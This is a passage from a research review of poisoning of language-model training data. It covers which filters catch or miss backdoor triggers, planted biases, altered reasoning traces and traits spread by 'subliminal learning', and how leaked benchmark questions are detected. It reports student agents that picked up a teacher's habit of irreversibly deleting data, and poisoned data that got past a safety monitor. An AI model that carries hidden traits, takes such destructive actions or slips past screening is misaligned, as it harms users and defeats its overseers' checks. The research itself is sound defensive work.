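Two quality classifiers scored Poison Fountain text higher than ordinary web text. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, which rates the educational value of web pages, gave it an average score of 1.21, against 1.14 for FineWeb. The classifier used for DCLM-baseline placed 42.6% of it above the threshold, against 11.2% of genuine English pages from an unfiltered crawl. If Poison Fountain text made up 1% of the English pages, filtering with the DCLM classifier alone would raise its share to about 3.7%. In the full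 pipeline, earlier rules remove nearly all of the text before it reaches the classifier.

Fluency does not fully explain these scores. A third tool, Iocaine, produces pages of titles, links and strings of words, with no readable prose. When the researchers scored these pages directly, the DCLM-baseline classifier put 89.7% of them above its threshold, although the full pipeline removed every one at an earlier stage.

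A more direct approach is to have a language model check the content. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same criteria as their human reviewers and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model reached 0.57 against the human labels, while the reviewers reached 0.92 among themselves. Three models estimated the overall defect rate about right but flagged different documents than the reviewers did. They missed broken logic and misused functions most often, since finding these requires reading the whole document. Such a model might help a developer estimate a source's defect rate, but it would be less reliable for choosing which documents to delete.

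### Poison with a proven effect

Nobody has shown that Poison Fountain changes a model, so the study also ran three published sets of poison through the pipelines, along with clean counterparts. One set contained film reviews with a rare-word trigger, another program code, and the third answers meant to undo a model's safety training. The pass rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. In some tests the poisoned version passed more often, partly because the added material made short documents longer, which helped them pass a length rule.

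Even the rare-word trigger, a crude form of poison, made little difference. With it, the film reviews lost 3.4 points when the researchers applied a series of individual filters and nothing in the three text pipelines. The whole loss came from a perplexity filter, which those pipelines do not include. This filter scored whole documents, whereas ONION, which did much better against such triggers, scores single words.

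### Biased answers among human-written examples

In controlled experiments, researchers know which examples are poisoned, so they can more easily see what a filter is responding to. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, used a language model to write answers that did the requested task but also included a bias, such as an advertisement for an invented company. A second model scored how noticeable the bias was, and the first model revised its answers to lower the score.

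With only 25 such answers among 10,000 training examples, a model promoted the company in 69.4% of its product review summaries. A smaller model trained on the first model's answers did so in 76.9% of its own. Neither showed the bias on other tasks, and both scored about as well as unpoisoned models on general tests.

The clean examples came from more than 70 existing language datasets, so most were probably human-written. The biased answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for the clean ones. The usual filter flags high-perplexity text, so it would tend to flag clean examples rather than biased ones, even with a mostly human-written baseline.

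The true difference may be smaller. Gemma 2 27B both wrote the biased answers and computed the perplexities, and a model tends to assign low perplexity to its own text. The clean answers also covered a wider range of tasks, some of which may require less predictable text. The averages alone are not enough to calculate a detection rate, which depends on how much the two groups overlapped.

Three detectors of offensive or prejudiced language did not help either. One gave both kinds of answer a toxicity score of zero. Another rated 61.4% of the clean answers negative but only 32.9% of the biased ones, perhaps because the advertisements softened summaries of customers' complaints. A language model also rated each answer for bias from 1 to 10, without being told which bias to expect. Its scores for the biased answers were indistinguishable from its scores for clean answers to other tasks.

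### Altered reasoning among machine-written examples

*Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) tested similar defenses where the clean text was machine-written. It used s1K, a set of 1,000 questions with answers and reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before answering. The attack changed only the traces, leaving the questions and correct answers intact. Ten altered traces on chemistry problems made a model recommend an invented textbook in 79% of its answers to questions about learning materials. The poisoned training set also improved the model's scores on standard reasoning tests, which would encourage developers to use it.

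The researchers tested the defenses on 100 altered traces and 100 clean ones. A perplexity threshold that caught 15% of the altered traces also removed 18% of the clean ones. In samples this small, the two rates are effectively equal, so the filter did no better than deleting traces at random. The altered traces were not unusually predictable either, since their perplexity scores overlapped heavily with those of the clean traces.

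A language model that checked the traces for inconsistent reasoning did somewhat better. At a setting that flagged 2% of the clean traces, it caught 4% of the altered ones. At a setting that flagged 14% of the clean traces, it caught 41% of the altered ones when the attacker's inserted reasoning abruptly changed the subject, but only 18% when another model had blended it in. The clean traces and the checker were the same in both cases, so the difference is due to how well the insertion fitted its surroundings.

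Even at the 41% detection rate, the checker would flag about 139 clean traces to find four altered ones in a set of 1,000 traces with ten altered. If the alterations were well blended, it would find about two.

### Anomaly detectors on mathematics data

*Thought-Transfer* tried only perplexity and a language model. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested three anomaly detectors designed for text. Its attack makes a trained model more likely to reveal questions that other people contributed to its training data. In the strongest case, poison let an outsider recover about 8.8% of the training questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%.

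The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones from OpenMathInstruct, a largely machine-written collection of math problems and solutions. They ran each detector on the instructions alone, the responses alone, and both together, for a total of nine tests. Each test flagged the most anomalous 2% of the examples after removing duplicates.

Five of the nine tests caught none of the 100 poisoned examples. Flagging 2% at random would usually catch about two, so these tests did only slightly worse than chance. A sixth did exactly as well as random flagging.

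Context Vector Data Description (CVDD) performed best. It learns a few typical patterns of attention to words and flags texts that fit them poorly. Applied to the responses alone, it caught 38.8% of the poisoned examples, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. These figures imply that it flagged only about 1.3% of the benign responses. The poisoned responses differed in type from the worked solutions around them, which probably helped. When the instructions were included, it caught only 14.3%.

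A detector called DATE, applied to the instructions, caught 40% of the poison, but only 2% of what it flagged was poisoned. With a limit of about 100 flags, that 40% amounts to only two poisoned instructions out of five. The other poisoned examples must have repeated the same few instructions and disappeared when the researchers removed duplicates. Counting repeats before removing them might have exposed this version of the attack more easily than any of the detectors did.

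A language model that judged each example for relevance, safety and privacy caught 4.1% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged about 230 benign ones. Each poisoned example was acceptable mathematics data on its own, so the model had little reason to flag it.

### A study in which filters found the poison

*Insider Training*, an earlier study by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues from LASR Labs, a research programme in London, found more favorable results. They tried to train a model to praise either turkeys or the United Kingdom while appearing to train it to be concise. In one version of the attack, they replaced a quarter of 500 machine-written prompts from Alpaca with handmade ones meant to get the model to talk about the chosen subject. A second model then rewarded answers that praised that subject.

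The researchers tested three filters, two of which used Alpaca as the clean reference. The most successful filter compared each prompt's embedding with its nearest neighbors in the suspect data and in the reference data, and flagged prompts that were consistently closer to the suspect data. The table shows how many poisoned and clean prompts each filter flagged.

| Filter | Turkey prompts flagged | Clean prompts flagged | UK prompts flagged | Clean prompts flagged |
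|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 68% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Word frequency | 32% | 1% | 11% | 1% |
| Language-model judge | 19% | 0% | 7% | 3% |

Although the turkey prompts were fluent, the embedding filter caught two thirds of them with hardly any false alarms. One likely reason is that turkeys appear in only 0.1% of Alpaca, while the United Kingdom appears in 2.2%. The turkey prompts therefore have many close neighbors in the suspect data and few in the reference. In the work of Koh and colleagues, poisoned items passed a nearest-neighbor test because they resembled one another. A filter with a trusted reference set can use that same resemblance to detect them.

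The filters were much less useful when half of the prompts were ordinary Alpaca prompts that invited talk about the United Kingdom. The embedding filter caught 11% of these and the word-frequency filter 6%. The judge caught 23%, but it also flagged 16% of the clean prompts.

The filters also did poorly against a second attack, in which the researchers told a generator to love a chosen subject and then trained the model on its concise answers. After the researchers had removed every explicit reference to the subject, the filters flagged between 2% and 16% of the answers, about as many as randomly deleting a tenth of the data would have removed.

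The filters' success with prompts about turkeys also came under easy conditions. Poison made up a quarter of a small dataset, so these prompts formed a dense group. A few such prompts scattered through millions of documents would have fewer close neighbors.

The filters raised more false alarms when the type of clean data changed. The researchers set the thresholds on Dolly, a human-written collection of instructions, then ran the filters on a clean set of harmful requests of the kind developers use to teach models to refuse. The word-frequency filter should have flagged 10% of these but flagged 77.6%. The embedding filter stayed closer to its target, at 13.6%.

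### Fluency or the baseline

The next table compares several tests that used machine-written clean text. The last column gives the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, which is zero for a filter that deletes text at random.

| Source | Test | Poison flagged | Clean text flagged | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thought-Transfer* | Perplexity | 15% | 18% | −3 |
| *Thought-Transfer* | Consistency check, blended insertions | 18% | 14% | 4 |
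| *Insider Training* | Embeddings, UK prompts | 6% | 0% | 6 |
| *Thought-Transfer* | Consistency check, abrupt insertions | 41% | 14% | 27 |
| Furukawa and Oprea | CVDD on responses | 39% | 1% | 38 |
| *Insider Training* | Embeddings, turkey prompts | 68% | 1% | 67 |

Filters range from useless to fairly good at catching harmful text that reads normally, so a machine-written baseline does not by itself defeat them. They can also fail when the baseline is human-written. The biased answers in *Cascading Adversarial Bias* had lower perplexity than mostly human-written text, and ordinary sentences used as triggers had already got past the ONION filter in human-written film reviews in 2020. Fluency is enough to explain why the usual perplexity filter fails.

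The baseline matters more for a filter that flags overly predictable text. Suppose log perplexity has a standard deviation of 0.4 for both clean and biased answers, and the groups center on their average perplexities of 14.1 for clean answers and 7.8 for biased ones. A filter that flagged the most predictable 5% of clean answers would then catch about 43% of the biased ones, but only 5% if the clean answers were as predictable as the biased ones. With median perplexities of 31 for Poison Fountain and 42 for FineWeb, the same change would reduce detection from about 19% to 5%.

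These figures depend on the assumed spread, and the gap behind the first is probably inflated because the same model wrote and scored the biased answers. They still suggest that a machine-written baseline mainly removes a weaker clue, which only a different filter could have used. The heavy overlap of perplexity scores in *Thought-Transfer* fits this explanation, but that study also differs from the others in its poison, subject matter and scoring model.

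A direct test would keep the poison fixed and change only the baseline from human to machine-written text. None of these experiments does this, though *Phantom Transfer* comes closest. Draganov and colleagues ran their word-frequency test on the same poisoned data against both Alpaca and a clean version of the poisoned dataset. The same generator had written the clean version with the same request for brevity but without the hidden preference.

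The second reference should have made the test much more sensitive, because it removed most harmless differences in style and length, but neither version consistently stopped the attack. Both references were machine-written, so comparing them shows the effect of a closer match, not the effect of replacing human text. To measure the effect of replacing human text, researchers could hide the same poisoned documents among human-written pages and then among machine-written rephrasings of those pages, and compare detection at the same false-positive rate.

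## What if the model that writes the data is the source of the problem?

In most of the experiments described so far, somebody added poisoned documents to a larger body of clean text. A generator can also have an unwanted trait itself, such as a political bias or a tendency to take risky actions, even if no attacker put it there. If that generator wrote most of a dataset, most of the documents are affected, and the assumption that most of the text is clean fails.

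In the contamination model, the affected share ε is then above one half and may be 1. If it is 1, the baseline consists entirely of affected text. A filter that removes the documents with the top 1% of scores removes 1% of the affected documents, and every document it keeps is affected.

In a mixed dataset, the filter can increase the share of text that comes from a flawed model. Suppose one generator with an unwanted trait wrote all the machine-written text in the earlier invented baseline, or 80% of the documents. The filter that flags the top 1% deletes almost only human documents, so the affected share rises slightly, to 80.8%. The stricter filter, which keeps the half of the documents nearest the median, raises it to about 90%.

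### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The affected text may show no visible sign of the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Nature* published their study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study. Cloud's team told a model, the teacher, to prefer owls and had it write unrelated material such as sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those sequences, it also came to prefer owls. Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way.

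The effect also occurs with material other than numbers. Egan and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight other combinations of material and trait. The materials included lists of colors and minerals, reasoning about everyday questions, and news summaries. They removed references to the chosen animal using word rules and a language-model judge, then trained each student on 10,000 examples. At least one preference transferred through each kind of material, but not every preference transferred. With news summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, while one for giraffes did not transfer at all.

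In the original study, the effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. It nearly disappeared when Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on text from GPT-4o, as Draganov and colleagues note. A theorem in the original study helps explain why. If the student starts from the teacher's base model, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's text, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. The theorem does not guarantee that a particular trait will appear, and the giraffe result shows that it may not.

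A developer who fine-tunes a model on text from a sibling of that model meets this condition, but one who trains a new model from scratch on rephrased web pages does not, because the new model starts with random weights.

### Why no single document stands out

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured how much each document contributes. They defined a preference gap, which compares the probability of a text x under biased instructions with its probability under neutral ones:

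G(x) = log p(x | biased) − average log p(x | neutral).

In text from the biased teacher, the expected gap equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the biased and neutral outputs, which measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative. A single document's gap can be positive or negative, but the total tends to grow as documents accumulate.

A single example's gap barely predicted how far training on it moved the student toward the trait, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. Liu and colleagues also sorted the examples by gap into ten groups and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. A group's average gap predicted the student's total movement much better, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.85. Some of that improvement comes from averaging, which removes noise.

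As an invented example, suppose the gaps follow a normal distribution, with an expected value of +0.01 for a biased document and −0.01 for a neutral one. A threshold that flags 1% of neutral documents would then flag only 1.4% of biased ones. Over 10,000 documents, the gaps would total about +100 for a biased set and −100 for a neutral one, with a standard deviation of 14. The defender could therefore tell the two sets apart with near certainty but not identify which documents to delete.

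Judging documents in groups is one way around the limit on outlier tests, but it requires knowing which documents belong together. A defender who screens the output of one generator knows this, but also needs something to compare the documents with, which is harder to get. To compute the preference gap, the defender has to guess what the trait is. A two-sample test requires text from the same generator without the trait.

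Egan and colleagues avoid the guess by looking for what a generator's datasets have in common instead of what is unusual in them. They fine-tune copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and record how each dataset changes the weights. For any direction v in the space of weights, they define

inconsistency = (variance of the change along v) / (average change along v)².

Different datasets teach different skills, so the changes that carry skills vary, but a trait that affects everything the teacher writes produces nearly the same change each time. In tests on animal preferences, removing the direction found this way suppressed the preference with almost no loss in task performance. The tests used one model with 7 billion parameters. The method always returns some direction, so a researcher still has to check whether it represents a trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning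 Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes another method that works on a whole dataset and recovers instructions reflecting the hidden trait.

### How far the effect reaches

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why the starting model matters. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that pushes a model's behavior in some direction when added to its internal activations. They found that telling a teacher to love an animal has roughly the same effect as adding a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's text. Removing the vector from the teacher while it was writing eliminated nearly all of the effect on the student.

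The vector also slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, in a way that differs from model to model, so a different model learns little from the numbers. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that a student can learn the hidden signal only if its weights share the teacher's geometry.

Other results suggest that subliminal learning is fragile. Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the number of added weights. The effect grew as they added more weights, then shrank past a certain point, and it vanished when they trained all of the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only under low-rank training.

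The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 12.9% with no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that demonstrations have also usually needed tens of thousands of generated examples. A synthetic dataset easily supplies that many, so this is less of an obstacle than the other two. However, training a model from scratch changes all of its weights, and these experiments don't show that a trait would pass through unrelated text in that setting. The risk is better established for fine-tuning, where developers often use LoRA and may generate the data with a related model.

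### Filters against a biased generator

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether filtering could stop an unsafe habit from spreading between AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Their teacher model tended to delete things it could have archived. They collected its plans for tasks that required no deletion, discarded every plan that contained a word such as "delete" or "remove", and trained student models on the rest.

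The students still picked up the habit. In a simulated environment where their actions took effect, students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of runs, compared with 6.4% for the original model. In a simpler test where agents only stated a plan, students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of cases, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Results varied between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8%, and some of the increase in the simpler test came from the training format rather than the teacher's habit. Having a language model audit the examples did not prevent the transfer either.

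The word filter failed to clean the data, but its discard rates were evidence of a problem with the generator. Across three runs, it discarded between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans and less than 1% of the comparison teachers' plans. A defender who tracked these rates by source would have good reason to distrust the biased teacher, but would miss the difference by looking only at the surviving plans.

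In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues tested the widest range of defenses, using short answers from models with a hidden preference for a political figure, a religion or a country. Unlike in ordinary subliminal learning, the preference passed between unrelated models. Their word-frequency and language-model filters caught every poisoned example from a standard backdoor that used an odd inserted word, while flagging 0% and 6% of the clean examples, respectively.

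Neither filter flagged more than 5.8% of the biased answers. The judge reached that figure when it was given the target and a description of how the attack worked. Without that information, it flagged 0.1% to 1.2% of the biased answers, less than the 7.8% it flagged in a clean set from the same kind of generator. The ordinary word-frequency filter flagged 4.1% to 5.1% of the biased answers and 3.6% of the clean ones.

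The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the generator's preferred subject as its favorite after training on the data that each defense did not remove. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Preferred subject | Random deletion of 10% | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Isolation forest | Rewriting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 50% | 32% |
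| Reagan | 78% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 49% | 65% | 57% | 76% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Each figure rests on about 50 questions, so a gap of about 15 points between two defenses could be due to chance. By that standard, none of the four outlier methods did clearly better than random deletion on any subject. Having another model rewrite every answer helped more, but not for the United Kingdom. Rewriting is the only defense in the table that changes the documents it keeps.

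Draganov and colleagues even trained a classifier on known examples of the biased answers. It chose among five categories (clean text and the four preferences) and was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a follow-up post, *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* (2026), the researchers say they cannot point to the poison in any particular sample.

These results have important limits. Spectral signatures and activation clustering are designed to find a deviant minority, but most of the datasets were entirely poisoned and so had none. The failures are therefore weak evidence of how the methods would perform if a biased generator had written 5% of the data. All of the answers were short, and the researchers tested only fine-tuning.

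The effect also depended on the share of the data that was biased. A set with 2,000 biased answers out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, whereas Souly and colleagues found that their backdoor depended on the number of poisoned documents. A reader commenting on the follow-up post suggested that the results differ because a preference affects ordinary answers, so ordinary clean examples counteract it, but clean examples without a trigger don't weaken the response to that trigger. If so, mixing in text from other sources should weaken a general bias.

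Diluting poisoned data with clean data is not always safe, though. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a hidden backdoor once a developer adds clean, contrasting data. Testing a dataset in isolation can therefore understate its risk. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) also showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can get past a safety monitor and still make a small research model misaligned.

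### Why most poison does not pass through a generator

Liang and colleagues found in tests that ordinary poison rarely reaches a generator's output, which is the best evidence against this concern. Most attacks affect only a narrow subject or inputs that contain a trigger, and few of the prompts a developer uses to generate data involve either.

Let q be the share of prompts that touch the poisoned subject, a the chance that the generator then writes poisoned content, and b the chance that it does so on any other prompt. The poisoned share of its output is

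qa + (1 − q)b.

For a narrow attack, b is close to zero, so the poisoned share cannot be much larger than q. Liang and colleagues estimated q for four pairings of a poisoned subject with a collection of prompts. The collections held about 160,000 to 3.2 million prompts, and q ranged from practically zero to 0.24%. An attacker can raise a by poisoning the generator's training data more heavily, but cannot control q.

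The generators in their main experiments had trained on data that was 2% poisoned. The poisoned share of the output sometimes exceeded the 0.1% they give as a summary. For backdoors it ranged from zero to 0.45%, and for one attack that taught a false fact it reached 1.1%. This is well above any of their estimates of q, which suggests that some poison leaked into answers to other prompts. But it is still about half the share in the original data. Generation therefore diluted the poison in every ordinary attack they tried, although attacks designed to spread can weaken this protection.

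The formula also shows why these findings do not contradict the work on biased generators. A general trait can influence the answer to any prompt, so b is no longer small and the choice of prompts offers little protection. The two lines of research also measure different things. Liang and colleagues counted outputs that contained the poisoned content itself, so their count would include none of the number sequences in the owl experiment, even though those sequences changed the student.

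Even for narrow poison, a small share of a dataset can be many documents. In a dataset of ten million documents, 0.1% is 10,000, far more than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. But their documents all contained the trigger, and text generated from ordinary prompts rarely would, so most of those 10,000 would not help create the backdoor.

The protection is weakest for specialized datasets. If a developer uses a generator to write only product reviews, q could be close to 1 for poison about products. The attack in *Cascading Adversarial Bias* targeted a whole type of task, and its bias carried over to a second model.

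## Do tests for leaked benchmark questions weaken too?

Machine-written text makes leaked benchmark questions harder to detect. Developers who hold the training data usually run an overlap test, which searches the data for word sequences from the benchmark but misses questions that a model has reworded. Researchers without the data can run a likelihood test, which checks whether a question is suspiciously predictable to a model. This test tends to wrongly flag machine-written text as text the model has seen. Both tests are still useful, and likelihood tests can be very accurate on exact copies of some math problems.

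### Reworded questions

Overlap tests check for shared n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. GPT-3's developers treated a shared 13-gram as leakage, and GPT-4's developers used a shared 50-character string. A 40-word question contains 28 sequences of 13 words. Changing one word near the middle breaks 13 of them. Changing every thirteenth word breaks them all, and a paraphrase usually changes far more words than that.

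In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed how much an overlap test could miss. They used a language model to reword the questions in three benchmarks, checked that the test no longer recognized them, and trained other models on the reworded questions.

| Benchmark | Model | Original score | Score after training on reworded questions |
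|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM-8K (school math) | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

GPT-4, then a leading model, scored 67.0 on HumanEval. The experiment was deliberately extreme, since the MMLU models trained for 16 passes over a reworded copy of the test. It shows how much leakage can inflate a score but doesn't measure how much leakage had inflated any published score.

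The researchers also mixed 100 reworded pairs of questions with 100 unrelated pairs. A test for shared 10-grams found none of the reworded pairs. Comparing embeddings worked better, but no single threshold worked for every subject. With one encoder, the F1 score (which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, with a maximum of 1) was 0.985 for sociology and 0.111 for US history. Their own method uses embeddings only to find the closest training items, then uses a language model to check whether each pair is the same question. Its F1 score was at least 0.94 on every MMLU subject they tried.

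With this method, Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 machine-written exercises. They found 31 in a sample of ordinary code 25 times as large, so matches were about 17 times as dense in the machine-written set. This is partly because CodeAlpaca, like HumanEval, consists of short exercises. Matches can arise without copying from the benchmark. For example, one matching exercise is to sum the numbers from 1 to n, which any generator might produce.

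### Duplicates in a recent training set

A larger search found many more matches. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. They embedded all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. Then, for each test question, they had a language model judge the 100 closest matches in each dataset.

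Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The researchers applied the published cleaning methods of several leading developers to the duplicates they had confirmed. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

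Measured against human labels on 190 pairs, the judge missed up to 30% of some kinds of duplicate and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the other pairs. False matches matter because each question has many candidates. At a 1% error rate, a question with no duplicates would have a 63% chance of at least one false match among 100 candidates. A stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs, which should have removed many of the false matches. The MBPP result is fairly safe even without that check, since about 40% of a sample of close matches were duplicates, but the CodeForces figure is less certain.

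The definition of a duplicate is also broad. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers write all the time, so many of the duplicates are probably ordinary code that nobody took from the benchmark. They can still affect scores. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples each, including four machine-written variants of every question in half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. That rate matched their estimate of how common duplicates of an MBPP problem are in Olmo's data. After ten passes, the models' accuracy on the *other* half of MuSR was 10 to 11 points higher than that of models trained on clean data, although part of the gap for Olmo arose because the clean model got worse.

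Dropping the leaked questions and rescoring the model may therefore leave much of the advantage in place, but the effect varied by benchmark. Reworded logic puzzles from ZebraLogic barely raised scores. Duplicates of MBPP problems also raised scores on HumanEval, and that gain looks more like real learning.

Overlap tests are still worth running. The same search found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test questions word for word in Olmo's data, an error the Olmo team has since fixed. A developer who rephrases web pages to make training data can also run the test on the original pages, before the generator changes the wording. This doesn't help with pages that other people have already rewritten.

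### Min-K% Prob

Likelihood tests are a form of membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, introduced one called Min-K% Prob. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words the model finds very improbable, while a text from the training data contains fewer. Their test takes the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages the logarithms:

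Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum covers only the E least probable tokens. A score close to zero suggests that the model has seen the text. In effect this is an outlier test in reverse, because a lack of odd words is the warning sign.

K = 20 worked best in their trials, so only two tokens determine the score of a ten-token question. The probabilities below are invented.

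| Ten-token question | Two lowest probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, not in the training data | 0.01 and 0.02 | −4.26 |
| Human-written, in the training data | 0.05 and 0.10 | −2.65 |
| Machine-written, not in the training data | 0.10 and 0.15 | −2.10 |

A threshold of −3 correctly separates the two human-written questions. It also classifies the machine-written question as seen, because fluent, generic text may contain no improbable words.

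Researchers usually rate these tests by AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random seen text above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for perplexity alone.

### Differences in date

Much of that success may have come from the choice of texts. The seen texts were Wikipedia event pages created before 2017, and the unseen ones were pages created after the start of 2023. A test could separate the two groups by the new names and subjects in the later pages.

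In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) removed this difference by drawing both groups from the same Wikipedia snapshot. For a model with 12 billion parameters, the AUC of Min-K% Prob was 0.517, barely above guessing. When they replaced the unseen pages with ones created from August 2023 onward, the AUC rose to 0.719. They could not reproduce the earlier experiments exactly, so they did not conclude that dates explained all of the original result.

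A "blind" test that never consults the model can expose such a problem, because it should do no better than guessing. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that blind tests did do better on the evaluation sets then in use. The paper attributes this to dates, to small differences in how researchers collected the two groups, and to unusual texts that remain easy to tell apart even when the groups match on average.

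*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) built a much stricter comparison from the training data of OLMo 2. It matched seen and unseen texts on word frequencies, and on date and quality where possible, then confirmed that a blind classifier did no better than guessing. The best of 18 methods averaged an AUC of 0.68, and Min-K% Prob averaged 0.66. Tests that use more compute face a similar limit. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) trained many comparison models and still found AUCs below 0.7 in practical settings.

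The more effective methods in *OLMo-Detect* did better on curated sets of math problems, averaging 0.86, than on other material, where they averaged 0.59. On GSM8K problems, with models of 32 billion parameters, the five best methods averaged 0.97 or higher. A likelihood test can therefore be good evidence that a model trained on exact copies of such problems, if the tester has comparable unseen problems from the same source.

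Small edits can defeat a test that flags text as training data when its perplexity is low. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in Wikipedia passages from the training data with similar ones. A threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of unseen passages flagged only 2.3% of the edited copies, probably because the substitutions made the wording awkward. A fluent rewrite by a language model may instead have low perplexity, but that would be true whether or not the original was in the training data.

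### Machine-written text that looks familiar

*Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (Naseh and Mireshghallah, 2025) measured this second error by testing GPT-Neo, an openly available model, on Wikipedia passages. When the unseen passages were human-written, perplexity had an AUC of 0.66. The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 the first 30 tokens of each unseen passage and had it write the rest. The AUC fell to 0.20, which means the test ranked text that GPT-Neo had never seen above its real training data 80% of the time. For Min-K% Prob, the AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.17.

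Dividing the log-perplexity by the text's compressed size avoided the reversal, though the researchers do not know why. With this method, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.75 even though the seen passages were the same, so machine authorship evidently still affected the score, but in the opposite direction.

A theoretical result helps explain the confusion. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, proved that the best possible score is the same for detecting training data and for detecting machine-written text:

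Λ(x) = P_M(x) / P_Q(x),

where P_M is the probability of the text under the model and P_Q is its probability in human writing. The proof assumes an idealized model that reproduces exactly how often each text occurred in its training data. If a text occurred k times among N documents, and human writing would lead one to expect N × P_Q(x) occurrences, the ratio is k / (N × P_Q(x)). Real models do not keep such counts. Their ratio can be high because they trained on the text or because it is the kind of text that models write. In experiments with existing methods, the rankings on the two tasks had a correlation of about 0.7, and a detector of machine-written text came first on both.

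The changing mix of text on the web makes it harder to choose a fair comparison. If a share m of the unseen texts is machine-written, the AUC is a weighted average of the two results for perplexity:

AUC = (1 − m) × 0.66 + m × 0.20.

At 24%, the share that Visokay and colleagues estimated for a recent web crawl, the AUC would be 0.55. At 35%, the share that Pew Research Center found among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, it would be 0.50, and the test would do no better than chance. The real drop may be smaller, because those shares include pages that people wrote and a model only edited.

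A recent page looks less familiar if it mentions new events but more familiar if a model wrote it, so the net error depends on when and where the tester collected the unseen texts. When Shi, Xiang and colleagues stopped matching their two groups, individual AUCs changed by up to 0.42. On one collection of web pages about math, the AUC rose by 0.29 for perplexity and fell by 0.31 for the compression-based score.

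Testing many texts together can make a weak signal usable. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference works on language models only when texts are pooled like this. Benchmarks suit the approach, since the tester already knows which questions belong together. But pooling amplifies a difference in style as much as it does a sign of leakage. Suppose a tester compares the average scores of 500 benchmark questions and 500 unseen ones. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations would be about three times the standard error, which is strong evidence that the two sets differ but doesn't show whether leakage or style is the cause. The unseen questions need to come from the same period and the same writers or generator as the benchmark.

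### Planted test records

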